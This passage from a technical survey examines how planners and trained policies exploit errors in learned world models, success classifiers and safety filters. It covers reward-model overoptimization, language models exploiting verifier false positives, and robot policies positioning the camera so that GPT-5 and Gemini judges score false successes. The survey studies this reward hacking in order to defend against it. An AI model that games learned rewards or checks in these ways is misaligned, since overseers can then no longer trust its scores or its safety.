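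If a working plan and a failing plan lead to the same predicted latents, no score computed from those latents alone, including the safety margin, can distinguish them. Raising the threshold would reject both plans or neither. The system needs other information, such as the actions themselves or a second model's prediction. Simple properties of the actions helped a little on Wall, where the share of actions outside the range of the training data scored 0.63. The same measure scored 0.56 on Cube, where adversarial plans mostly stayed within that range.

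### The data error behind the Wall failures

The Wall failures came from a mismatch in the released training data, which pair each image with a stored position of the agent. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates, so it underestimated by half how far an action moves the agent's position, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The validation loss was still normal, presumably because the held-out data contained the same mismatch.

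To confirm this, Tian and colleagues corrected the positions with the simulator and fine-tuned the model on them. CEM's success rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Reading the positions from the images worked about as well, with 85% success and an adversarial rate of 3%. Extra training alone did not help. On 50 problems, the same fine-tuning gave 42% success with the original positions and 84% with the corrected ones.

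This is unusually clear evidence that planners exploited a particular model error, but it makes Wall a special case. DINO-WM's rates of 52% and 68% come from a model trained on faulty records. The researchers did not trace the other failures in the same way, so the cause of the 47% rate on Reacher is still unknown.

A delivery robot could have the same problem. If its logs recorded half the true distance travelled after each motor command, a model trained on them would still pass a test on other logs from the same robot. A planner using that model could then choose commands that are predicted to stop the robot a metre before an edge but would actually drive it over.

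### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose a repair that compares a plan's actions with the states that the model predicts for them. They train a small network to estimate, from two successive latents, the action that led from one to the other. The planner applies this network to the predicted latents of each candidate plan and penalizes the plan if the estimated actions differ from the planned ones. If the plan commands a large movement but the predicted states show a small one, the mismatch is large. The researchers call this the round-trip check because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

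*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had already added a penalty of this type to the planning cost. It estimates each action separately, which is difficult when the world model predicts only one latent for every five actions. Moving three units and then one ends in the same place as moving two units twice, so no network can tell from the start and end states which happened.

To see what the network can recover, let $a$ be a block of $k$ actions and $s(a)$ their sum. Split the block into two parts. One gives every action an equal share, $s(a)/k$, and the other, $a^\perp$, contains the deviations from that share, which add up to zero. The two parts are orthogonal. For an estimate $\tilde g$ of the block, the squared error therefore splits as well:

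$$\|\tilde g-a\|^2=\frac1k\,\|s(\tilde g)-s(a)\|^2+\|\tilde g^\perp-a^\perp\|^2$$

If the next state depends only on the sum, the two latents contain no information about the deviations. The last term then penalizes even plans that would work, so Tian and colleagues drop it and compare only the sums. On TwoRoom, their network explained 96% of the variance of the sums in held-out data, while a network trained to estimate the single actions did no better than always guessing the average action.

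The network $g$ learns from pairs of real images by minimizing the average of $\|g(z_t,z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\|^2$. For a plan with $H$ blocks, the mismatch $r$ and the new planning cost $\tilde c$ are

$$r(a)=\frac1H\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\|^2,\qquad \tilde c(a)=\hat c(a)+\lambda\, r(a),\qquad \lambda=\beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted cost, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the candidates in the current round. Dividing by $\sigma(r)$ and multiplying by $\sigma(\hat c)$ puts both terms on the same scale, so $\beta$ is the only setting to choose. The network took 4.5 minutes to train on Wall and 15 minutes on Cube. It added 0.2% to the planning time on Wall and 3.1% on Cube.

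The condition for the check to work follows directly. Let $a^{\text{gen}}$ be the best plan that really reaches the goal and $a^{\text{adv}}$ the best adversarial plan, and suppose the model gives the adversarial plan the lower predicted cost. The planner ranks the working plan first if $\hat c(a^{\text{gen}})+\lambda r(a^{\text{gen}})<\hat c(a^{\text{adv}})+\lambda r(a^{\text{adv}})$, which rearranges to

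$$\lambda\,\bigl[r(a^{\text{adv}})-r(a^{\text{gen}})\bigr]>\hat c(a^{\text{gen}})-\hat c(a^{\text{adv}})$$

The right-hand side is the advantage that the model wrongly gives to the adversarial plan. The adversarial plan's mismatch must therefore be larger by enough to outweigh that advantage. If both plans match their predictions equally well, no value of $\lambda$ helps. The planner only compares candidates for the same problem, so the mismatch does not have to identify failing plans across different problems.

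The icy ramp fails this condition. The plan consists of ordinary driving commands, and the model predicts an ordinary descent. The network would infer the same commands from the predicted states, so the mismatch would be close to zero whether the ramp is dry or icy. The check tests whether a plan agrees with its prediction, and here they agree even though the prediction is wrong. It can catch plans that exploit how the model responds to unusual actions, but not a hazard that the model has never learned.

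### Comparison with other remedies

The table gives the success rate of CEM's final plan after 30 rounds, without replanning. A dash means Tian and colleagues report no result for that task.

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM alone | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clip actions to the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Stop early, at a round chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
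| Penalize disagreement among five predictors | 61% | – | – |
| Penalize mismatch in single actions | 64% | 71% | 78% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| Fine-tune on corrected positions | 82% | – | – |

Clipping cannot help when ordinary actions combine into a sequence that the model mispredicts. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the training range, and clipping left the adversarial rate at 16%. On Wall, clipping lowered the rate from 52% to 37%, while the round-trip check lowered it to 10%.

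Early stopping has a different limit, because the right moment to stop varies by problem. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems in at least one round, but no single round solved more than 56% of them.

The ensemble penalty lowers a plan's score when several predictors disagree about it. Four of the five predictors were retrained versions of the released one and presumably learned from the same faulty positions. If so, they would tend to agree on the error that the planner exploited. Such penalties may work better when the predictors don't share a fault.

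Fine-tuning on corrected positions did slightly better than the check, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Fine-tuning removes the cause, but someone has to find the fault first, whereas the check improved the plans without anyone knowing about the fault.

When the researchers doubled the number of search rounds to 60, success with the check on Wall fell from 76% to 65%. That was still far above the 28% for CEM alone, but the drop suggests that a long enough search also finds plans that pass the check and still fail. On Cube and TwoRoom, the extra rounds made little difference.

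Replanning hides part of the problem. The standard protocol for Wall stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and measures success after a second plan. Under this protocol, CEM's success rate was 88% alone and 89% with the check. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* proposes another fix that leaves the world model unchanged. A plan's predicted final latent must match the goal's latent and also decode to the same description as the goal. Across four tasks with LeWorldModel, the method achieved a mean success rate of 94.8%, compared with 77.5% for CEM. It also replaces the search procedure and starts from a learned proposal, so the gain does not come from the added requirement alone.

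### Where the check does not help

The round-trip check raised success for all seven planners with high adversarial rates, and the gain was statistically significant for five of them. Success rose most for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. On Reacher, it rose only from 37% to 41%. That task controls joint torques, whose effects do not simply add up over a block of actions, so the sum of the actions is a poor target.

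For the six planners with low adversarial rates, the check did not significantly improve success and sometimes seemed to reduce it. Success fell from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on PushT, from 100% to 92% on PointMaze and from 86% to 80% for MPPI on TwoRoom. Any imperfect penalty steers the planner away from some good plans, and here there were few adversarial plans for it to prevent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems. This requires running plans that may fail, so where a failure could injure someone, it is practical only in a simulator.

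Another result on TwoRoom supports Lutter and colleagues' finding about prediction error. Recomputing some of the released model's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate of CEM rose slightly, from 7% to 10%.

### Retraining the world model

Another approach is to correct the model where planners exploit it, for example by running the planner's plans in a simulator, adding the outcomes to the training data and retraining. Agrawal and colleagues tried this with a gradient planner and DINO-WM. The success rate stayed at 76% on PushT and 80% on Wall. It rose from 68% to 88% on PointMaze, but even there the gap between the predicted and true distance to the goal did not shrink. They infer that adding data from the planner's own plans is not enough by itself.

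Their second method worked much better and needs no simulator. It trains the model on recorded steps after changing the latent and the action slightly, in whichever direction most increases the prediction error:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z,\ \|\delta_a\|_\infty\le\epsilon_a}\bigl\|\mathrm{pred}_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\ a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\bigr\|^2\Bigr]$$

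Here $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters, and $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_a$ limit the size of the changes. One gradient step is enough to approximate the worst change well. The gradient planner's success rose to 92% on PushT, 96% on Wall and 98% on PointMaze, and the gap between prediction and simulator shrank. According to the researchers, this is because the training smooths the predicted cost as a function of the actions, which leaves fewer false optima for the planner to settle in.

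That smoothing could be a problem near a hazard. The training target is still $z_{t+1}$, the outcome of the original action, so the model learns that a slightly different action leads to the same result. This is nearly true in the middle of the ramp, but at the edge a slightly different steering command determines whether a wheel goes over, and a model trained this way could learn to predict the same outcome for both commands. Agrawal and colleagues did not test safety constraints, but they found that changes that are too large can reduce performance.

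*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) instead trains the predictor to distinguish the recorded action's outcome from those of alternative actions. This raised planning success with LeWorldModel and reduced the real planning error. Predictions that differ between actions seem closer to what a safety check needs near an edge, but these experiments also measured only planning performance.

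Human judgement could supply corrections where new data would be dangerous to collect. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, train a world model on preferences between pairs of imagined trajectories. The labeller says which of the two looks more physically realistic, not which does the task better. This distinction matters, because a trajectory that cuts through a wall may reach the goal sooner. If $L(\tau)$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to the state changes in trajectory $\tau$, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses $\tau$ over $\tau'$ is

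$$P(\tau\succ\tau')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(L(\tau)-L(\tau'))}}$$

Training fits these probabilities to the labels, which makes the model assign higher probability to realistic state changes. Each preference carries little information, so with randomly chosen trajectories the method needed about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW needs fewer labels because it starts the imagined trajectories in states where several copies of the model disagree. With 1,600 labels, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in small mazes from 83.8% to 96.5%, compared with 89.7% for randomly chosen starting states. In the largest mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%.

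Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty, but not whether planners exploited the repaired models less. Their labels came from a program with access to the true dynamics instead of from people. People would probably notice a robot passing through a wall, but they would be less likely to object to one rolling smoothly down a ramp that is actually icy, since nothing in that trajectory looks unrealistic.

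### Short horizons and small searches

Some planners don't noticeably exploit errors in their models. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tested a planner that takes five action sequences from a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step and executes the first action of the best one. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, the predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers think this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

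This version of the planner also searched very little. It looked 15 steps ahead and made 75 model evaluations per decision, while the CEM planner used for comparison made 120,000. The smaller planner's candidates also stayed close to what the learned policy would have done. In other experiments, Spieler and Behnke found that a longer horizon or more gradient steps sometimes reduced performance, possibly because of errors in the model. These results fit the view that exploitation grows with the amount of search. Limiting the search may be a reasonable precaution, as long as the horizon still covers the robot's stopping distance.

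Some planning failures come from the choice of which predicted state to score, not from errors in the dynamics. Vesessook and Yang's *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* studies planners that score the predicted state at the end of a plan but execute only the first part before replanning, so the robot never reaches the scored point under that plan. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed the failures on PushT and TwoRoom. The main test by Tian and colleagues avoids this problem because it executes the whole plan.

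### From missed goals to safety violations

The finding that carries over most directly to safety is that adversarial plans look normal in the model's prediction, whether the task is to reach a goal or to avoid an accident. A safety classifier that uses only predicted latents cannot detect that the robot's actual state will differ from the predicted one.

Adversarial rates for reaching a goal are not accident rates. A plan reaches its goal only if it ends in a small region, so almost any large prediction error makes it fail. In a mostly empty yard, the same error would often leave the delivery robot in a different but equally safe place. An adversarial rate of 52% therefore does not mean that half of all plans would end in an accident. Near a hazard, however, an error too small to make the robot miss its goal can still cause an accident.

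Another difference is that a goal-reaching planner can exploit any error that brings the predicted ending closer to the goal, while a planner with a safety check exploits an error that makes a dangerous plan look safe only if that plan also scores better. In the ball-in-cup example it does score better, because going through the bottom is the easiest way in.

The biggest practical difference is whether the agent can replan. An agent that ends up on the wrong side of the wall can try again, but a robot that has had an accident may not be able to. The failure rate of the first plan therefore matters more for safety.

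The round-by-round test could measure this with a small change. A researcher would run the planner with its safety check in a simulator and execute the plan after every round. They would then take the problems where at least one round produced a safe and successful plan. The safety version of the adversarial rate would be the share of these problems where the final plan passes the check but causes a violation when executed. To separate dynamics errors from classifier errors, the researcher would also apply the classifier to the simulator's images. If it labels the real states unsafe but labelled the predicted ones safe, the error is in the dynamics.

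## States that fool the safety classifier

A false-safe error can also occur when the world model predicts a state correctly but the classifier misjudges it. Suppose nearly all the images labelled unsafe for the delivery robot show it lying on its side below the ramp. A classifier trained on them may respond mainly to tilt. It would then give a positive margin to a robot that stands level with one wheel over the edge, and the shortest path around the bend passes through that position.

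### How optimization produces confident mistakes

An adversarial example can differ very little from an ordinary input. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that small changes to the input can drastically change a neural network's output.

A linear score shows why a classifier can do well on noisy images and still fail on optimized ones. Let $s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i$, and suppose an attacker may change each of the $n$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. The most effective change follows the sign of each weight and raises the score by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which equals $\epsilon w n$ if all weights have the same size $w$. If a coin flip decides the sign of each change, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about $\epsilon w\sqrt n$. The optimized change is about $\sqrt n$ times as effective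 as the random one, a factor of about 14 for the 192 numbers in a LeWorldModel latent and nearly 390 for the 150,000 numbers in the image. A neural network is not linear, but a smooth one is nearly linear over small changes, so a similar argument applies.

The classifier also tends to make these mistakes with high confidence. If it converts its score $s$ into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, an optimizer that raises the score from −2 to 4 raises the probability of "safe" from 12% to 98%. An engineer who reviewed only the uncertain labels would miss this mistake. A planner that needs only a positive margin gains nothing by raising the score that far, so its mistakes may lie closer to the boundary.

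### What a planner can reach

Unlike an attacker, a planner has no intention of causing a wrong label. It also cannot edit the classifier's input directly. It changes the predicted latents only through its actions. By the chain rule, the slope of the margin with respect to the actions is

$$\nabla_a\,\ell(\hat z_t)=\Bigl(\frac{\partial \hat z_t}{\partial a}\Bigr)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\,\ell(\hat z_t)$$

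The first factor removes every latent direction that no action can produce. A plan with two motor commands at each of 25 steps contains 50 numbers, so small changes to it can move a predicted latent in at most 50 independent directions out of 192. If the world model is accurate, the planner can also reach only situations that could really occur, such as a robot with a wheel over the edge, and not a photograph covered in carefully computed noise.

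*Checking the Checkers* (2026) brings together studies of verifiers, which score a language model's answers during training. It concludes that a systematic false positive is exploitable only if the model can reach whatever triggers it. A false positive for the word "python" cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a false positive for the opening word "Certainly", that share levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time. By the same reasoning, a false-safe label does no harm in a corner of the yard that no useful route crosses.

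### Gradient planners and sampling planners

When the classifier predicts a negative margin at some step, a gradient planner changes the actions in whichever direction raises the predicted margin fastest. That may move the robot away from the edge or to a position that the classifier mislabels, and the slope alone is not enough to tell which.

A sampling planner that only accepts or rejects plans doesn't use the safety classifier's gradient, so it finds a mislabelled state only if a sample lands on one by chance. If that plan scores well on the task, the cross-entropy method (CEM) can then concentrate later samples around it. Some sampling planners also rank rejected plans by how badly they fail the safety check, so the size of the classifier's score affects their search.

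Younger compared gradient-based and sampling-based planners on the two navigation tasks, using a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard. The gradient method repeatedly replaced the learned functions with linear approximations and solved the simpler problem. In the main comparison, 58% of its episodes ended in a violation when it started from its own previous plan, but 21% did when it could start from a plan found by a small sampling search. With the same computing time, CEM and MPPI each had violations in 25% of episodes, and the difference from 21% could be due to chance. The gradient method's violations therefore seem to have come more from poor starting points than from following the gradient.

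Most violations followed plans already marked as unsafe, so a better sign of exploitation is how often a violation came soon after a plan that had passed. This happened about once in 900 steps for the gradient method without a sampled start and once in 2,000 for every other planner. The experiment does not separate wrong labels from wrong dynamics. Four of the six world models also had a limit on how fast their outputs could change with their inputs, which makes it harder for a small input change to flip a label.

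### Success classifiers in robotics

Researchers have studied the exploitation of learned labels most directly in robots that learn a task by trial and error. A classifier predicts from an image or other observation whether the task is done, and its output serves as the reward. Training a policy to maximize that output favors classifier errors more strongly than only requiring a plan to pass a safety check.

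In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) started from a classifier trained once, with examples of success as positives and states visited by a random policy as negatives. A policy in training soon reaches states that the random policy never visited, and the training data doesn't determine the classifier's output there. In *SERL*, which presents a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) use the term "adversarial" for states that wrongly score high as a result.

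The method of Fu and colleagues, VICE, retrains the classifier as the policy learns:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
2. Retrain the classifier to separate the success examples from the visited states.
3. Update the policy with the new classifier's output as its reward, and repeat.

When the classifier wrongly gives a state a high score, the policy learns to visit that state. VICE then uses the state as a negative example, which lowers its score. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot started 3 m from a goal that it had to reach at least once. It finished an average of 3.93 m away over five runs with the fixed classifier, farther than it started, and 0.62 m away with VICE. When a robot arm had to push an object to a target, the final distance was 0.25 with the fixed classifier and 0.11 with VICE.

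These distances are only indirect evidence, because Fu and colleagues do not report how many states the classifier mislabelled. VICE also did better on both tasks than training with the true success signal, which left distances of 1.01 and 0.17. Part of its advantage must therefore come from a reward that guides the policy towards the goal, not only from fewer false successes.

Singh and colleagues added human feedback to VICE and tested it on a real robot arm. At fixed intervals, the system showed a person the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question and asked whether the task was done. They also tried asking about the most uncertain states, but that worked less well. False successes occur only among states that the classifier labels as successes, and the policy seeks out those states.

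Each task began with 80 images of success. The person answered 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book, during one and a half to four hours of training. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Human answers | VICE and human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
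| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each task had only ten trials, but the difference between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is too large to be explained by chance variation between trials. The mug task needed only 25 questions for about 6,200 steps. A few labels can have a large effect when they cover the states that the optimizer prefers.

### The cost of automatic negatives

VICE labels every visited state a failure, including those where the robot succeeded. Let $p(s)$ be how common a state is among the success examples and $q(s)$ how common it is among the visited states. With unlimited data and equal numbers of both, an ordinary classifier converges to

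$$D(s)=\frac{p(s)}{p(s)+q(s)}$$

For a visited state that only looked like a success, $p(s)=0$ and the output is 0, as intended. But a true success that is equally common in both sets gets only 0.5, and one missing from the examples gets 0. VICE uses a modified classifier that in theory corrects for this once training has converged, but the wrong labels can mislead the policy before then. Human answers may have helped so much because each state the person confirmed as a success was added to the positive examples.

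Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, address a related problem. A classifier trained on automatic negatives can give a score near zero to promising states on the way to the goal, so the policy receives no guidance. Their method fits the classifier twice for each state $s$, once with $s$ added as a success and once with $s$ added as a failure. If $p_1$ is the probability of success in the first fit and $p_0$ the probability of failure in the second, the reward is

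$$r(s)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_0}$$

When $s$ resembles many recorded failures, the first fit struggles to call it a success and the reward is low. When $s$ resembles nothing in the data, both fits succeed and the reward is close to 0.5. If the classifier treats every state separately, the formula becomes

$$r(s)=\frac{G(s)+1}{N(s)+G(s)+2}$$

where $G(s)$ counts the state's appearances among the success examples and $N(s)$ counts the policy's visits. A state outside the examples starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 after eight visits, whereas an ordinary classifier could give it 0 after one.

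Refitting the classifier for every state would take too long, so Li and colleagues trained a network that approximates each fit with a single gradient step. In simulated mazes and robot tasks, policies learned faster with this reward than with VICE and often performed better at the end of training.

### When the classifier marks safety

When a classifier is trained to detect success, every visited state can be automatically labelled a failure, and the labels will be mostly right while success is rare. This doesn't work for a safety classifier, because most states that a delivery robot visits are safe. Labelling them all unsafe would soon lead the classifier to treat the whole yard as unsafe, while labelling them all safe would reinforce its errors wherever it already mistakes unsafe states for safe ones. Each state therefore needs a true label from a simulator, a sensor or a person.

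The label also has to come earlier, before the robot moves. A false success wastes one attempt, and the classifier can then learn from it, but the first evidence of a false-safe error may be an accident. To get the label in time, the system would have to test its plans in a simulator or show a person an image of the predicted state.

Singh and colleagues asked about the highest-scoring state because their policy maximized the score. A planner with a safety check maximizes return instead, so the state with the highest margin would usually show the robot in the middle of an empty yard. It would be more useful to ask about the lowest-margin step in the plan the planner is about to output. One answer may not be enough, because after the classifier is retrained, the planner can find a different dangerous plan that still passes the check.

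MURAL's optimism about unfamiliar states is useful for exploration, but it would be dangerous in a safety reward because it would draw the robot towards those states. The same estimate becomes cautious if the system accepts only states whose estimate meets a strict threshold. Applied to safety, MURAL's count-based formula gives a state a probability of $(G+1)/(G+N+2)$ of being safe, where $G$ is the number of safe records of that state and $N$ the number of unsafe ones. A state with no records gets 0.5 and fails a 95% threshold. A state with no unsafe records needs 18 safe ones to reach 95%.

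Engineers can also collect difficult examples in advance. *DA-WAM* (2026) trains the safety scorer of a driving world model on trajectories that stay close to an expert's path but have worse safety outcomes, and gives more weight to errors on unsafe candidates. To get the missing kind of example for the delivery robot without a fall, an engineer could switch it off, place it level with one wheel over the edge, secure it and photograph it. But a better classifier cannot help where the encoder merges safe and unsafe states, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) points out.

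### Reward-model overoptimization

The best-known measurements of this kind of exploitation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on the judgements of a larger "gold" model, which stood in for human preferences. They then optimized answers to score highly on the trained reward models. The trained models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

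Later work on robots shows that exploitation can increase without any fall in true performance. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several, using a learned model called Robometer to score each attempt from camera images. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of 120 trials after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the true measure.

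Robometer scored a random success above a random failure with probability 0.85. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the probability was 0.54, little better than guessing. The overall figure was high because most failures barely moved a drawer and were easy to recognize.

The researchers explain the increase with a formula for optimization that keeps the new policy close to the old one. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial share of outcome $c$ and $r$ the learned reward, the share after optimization is

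$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\mid c\bigr]}{\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]}$$

A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. When optimization is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, both above the overall average of 0.32, so both became more common. When optimization is strong, which outcomes become more common depends on the highest scores, and in some runs wrong-drawer failures displaced successes.

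A version of this rule for outcomes that compete directly was also correct when applied before training. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements, it predicted that the policy would learn to stack the wrong cube in only one. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

The formula also applies to planning, because MPPI weights its candidate plans the same way, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. Dangerous plans that pass a safety check gain weight if their average predicted return is higher than the average for all passing plans, at least when $\lambda$ is large. An engineer could test for this before using the planner by running one unoptimized batch of passing plans in a simulator. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for their version of the test.

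General-purpose models used as judges have the same weakness. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), many robot policies trained on rewards from GPT-5 and Gemini models reached high predicted progress while true success stayed near zero. Some policies learned to place objects or the camera so that the judge predicted success with high confidence. The paper's more conservative reward model was harder to exploit, but it gave too little credit for near misses, a drawback it shares with automatic negatives.

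### Evidence from inside world models

None of these robot experiments used a planner inside a learned world model. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, training robot policies entirely inside a video world model and using a learned classifier to decide whether each imagined attempt had succeeded. The classifier counted some imagined attempts as successes although the real ones failed, but the paper attributes this to errors in the predicted video, not the classifier. A search of preprints found no study that measures how often planners or policies exploit a learned safety classifier inside a world model, separately from errors in the dynamics.

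We found one experiment that counts true safety violations at different search budgets. Younger ran MPPI and CEM with 512 candidates per round and again with 128 times as many (65,536). On the simpler task, the share of episodes with a violation rose from 23% to 24% for MPPI and from 18% to 26% for CEM. It changed little on the more crowded task. Violations that occurred after a plan passed the safety check are more relevant to false-safe errors. Over 720 episodes per planner, these rose from 5 to 7 for MPPI and from 6 to 13 for CEM.

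The increases fit the selection argument, but the counts are small, Younger did not test the differences between budgets, and errors in the dynamics could have contributed. The argument does not predict a large increase. Under the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, going from 512 to 65,536 candidates raises the largest expected error only from $3.5\sigma$ to $4.7\sigma$, and less if the candidates share their errors. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would require many more episodes, or a task with a larger number of dangerous plans that score well.

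## How a safety policy trained in the model spreads labelling errors

A safety filter checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces it with a backup action if it looks unsafe. Researchers can train such a filter inside a world model, so that it learns to recognize danger before a failure happens. This training spreads each safety label, right or wrong, back to the states that lead to the labelled one.

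### The latent safety filter

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, the delivery robot may still have all its wheels on the concrete but be sliding down the icy ramp too fast for any command to stop it. Nakamura and colleagues built their latent safety filter to recognize such states.

They start from the margin function $\ell$, which defines the failure set as all latents with $\ell(z)<0$. They then train a safety value function $V$, which estimates the lowest margin the robot will meet from a state onwards if it acts as safely as it can:

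$$V(z)=\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}$$

Here $z'$ is the latent that the world model predicts after action $a$. The minimum keeps the worst moment, and the maximum picks the best action. A negative value means that the robot will fail whatever it does. This is the safety Bellman equation. The version for training adds a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single solution:

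$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\bigr\}$$

As a side effect, the discount can make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable, even if every label and prediction is correct. Suppose the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 from the failure onwards. The value $k$ steps before an unavoidable failure is then $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is positive, so the state looks safe, if the failure is at least 69 steps away.

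The backup policy takes the action with the highest value. During operation, the filter predicts the next latent under the proposed action. If that latent's value exceeds a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. In theory the threshold can be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated block task and 0.3 on a physical robot to allow for errors.

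### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

In the first test, a simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle using an image and its heading. This problem is small enough that the researchers could compute the exact safety value and count the filter's errors. The filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe and 2.1% unsafe. About 22% of states were truly unsafe, so it missed 1.4% of those.

The backup policy performed worse than these figures suggest. It failed from 10 of the 250 starting states where a perfect controller avoids the obstacle. A second filter, trained on the car's true position instead of images, wrongly labelled more states safe (1.1%), but its backup policy failed from only 4 starting states. The share of states wrongly labelled safe therefore does not alone predict how often the backup policy fails.

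In the block-lifting task, a neighbouring block fell in 36% of runs without the filter and 20% with it, and the arm completed the task in the other 80%. A rival filter that estimated the probability of a violation reduced the figure to 22%, but left 70% of runs unfinished. In one unsafe sequence, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

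On the physical robot, the filter supervised a policy that had learned to lift the bag of sweets by its closed end. The filter reduced spills from 11 to 4 in 15 lifts, and three of those four spills involved a single sweet. It also worked with bags of other colours, but it did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized these bags as similar but the learned dynamics did not fit them. They do not settle how errors in one learned part affect the safety of the whole system.

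### The maximum over actions searches for errors

The safety Bellman equation gives a partial answer, because its maximum over actions is itself a search. Suppose the robot is doomed, with ten possible actions that all lead to failures. Suppose also that the classifier labels each failure safe with an independent probability of 5%. The doomed state looks safe if at least one of the ten labels is wrong, which has probability

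$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

One step earlier, suppose each of ten actions leads to a different doomed state of this kind. This earlier state looks safe if any of those ten does:

$$1-\bigl(0.95^{10}\bigr)^{10}=1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.99$$

A classifier that recognizes 95% of failures can thus produce a value function that is almost always wrong two steps before a failure.

This calculation ignores discounting and assumes that whatever follows a missed failure looks safe. World models can make this assumption true. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a world model predicting that a car enters a failure region and then jumps to a safe place, because the model's training data did not include that region. The paper's filter treats such uncertain predictions as unsafe.

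If the failure stays visible, the classifier has another chance to detect it at every later step. For example, a robot that has fallen off the ramp will still be lying there in the next image. If the value function looks two failed steps ahead and the errors are again independent, the chance that the doomed state looks safe falls from 40% to 18%. With three steps, it falls to 9%. Chains of errors die out because each mislabelled failure has, on average, only half a mislabelled successor. With an error rate above 10%, that average exceeds one and chains can continue indefinitely. At a 20% error rate, the doomed state would look safe about 84% of the time, however far ahead the value function looked.

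These errors, like those for similar plans, are probably not independent. If the ten outcomes share one error, the chance that the doomed state looks safe stays at 5%.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) shows that the optimizer's curse also applies to errors in the value network, whatever their source. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by using one network to choose the action and another to evaluate it. This helps when the networks make different errors, but here both would learn from the same wrong safety labels.

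Training can also miss failures that the classifier labels correctly. On simulated humanoid tasks, *λ-Reachability* (2026) found that one-step updates do not reliably pass information about distant failures back to earlier states.

### The backup policy steers towards the error

Suppose the delivery robot starts to slide, and the classifier gives a positive margin to a level robot with one wheel over the edge. If the classifier correctly labels the other predicted outcomes as falls, the backup policy will steer towards the edge because that is the only outcome labelled safe.

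The safety policy may choose an action that the classifier wrongly labels safe, even when a real escape exists. If one of ten actions is safe and the other nine lead to failures, there is a 37% chance that the classifier labels at least one of the nine safe. The classifier's training loss does not reward scores beyond a small margin, so the mislabelled action may score as high as the safe one.

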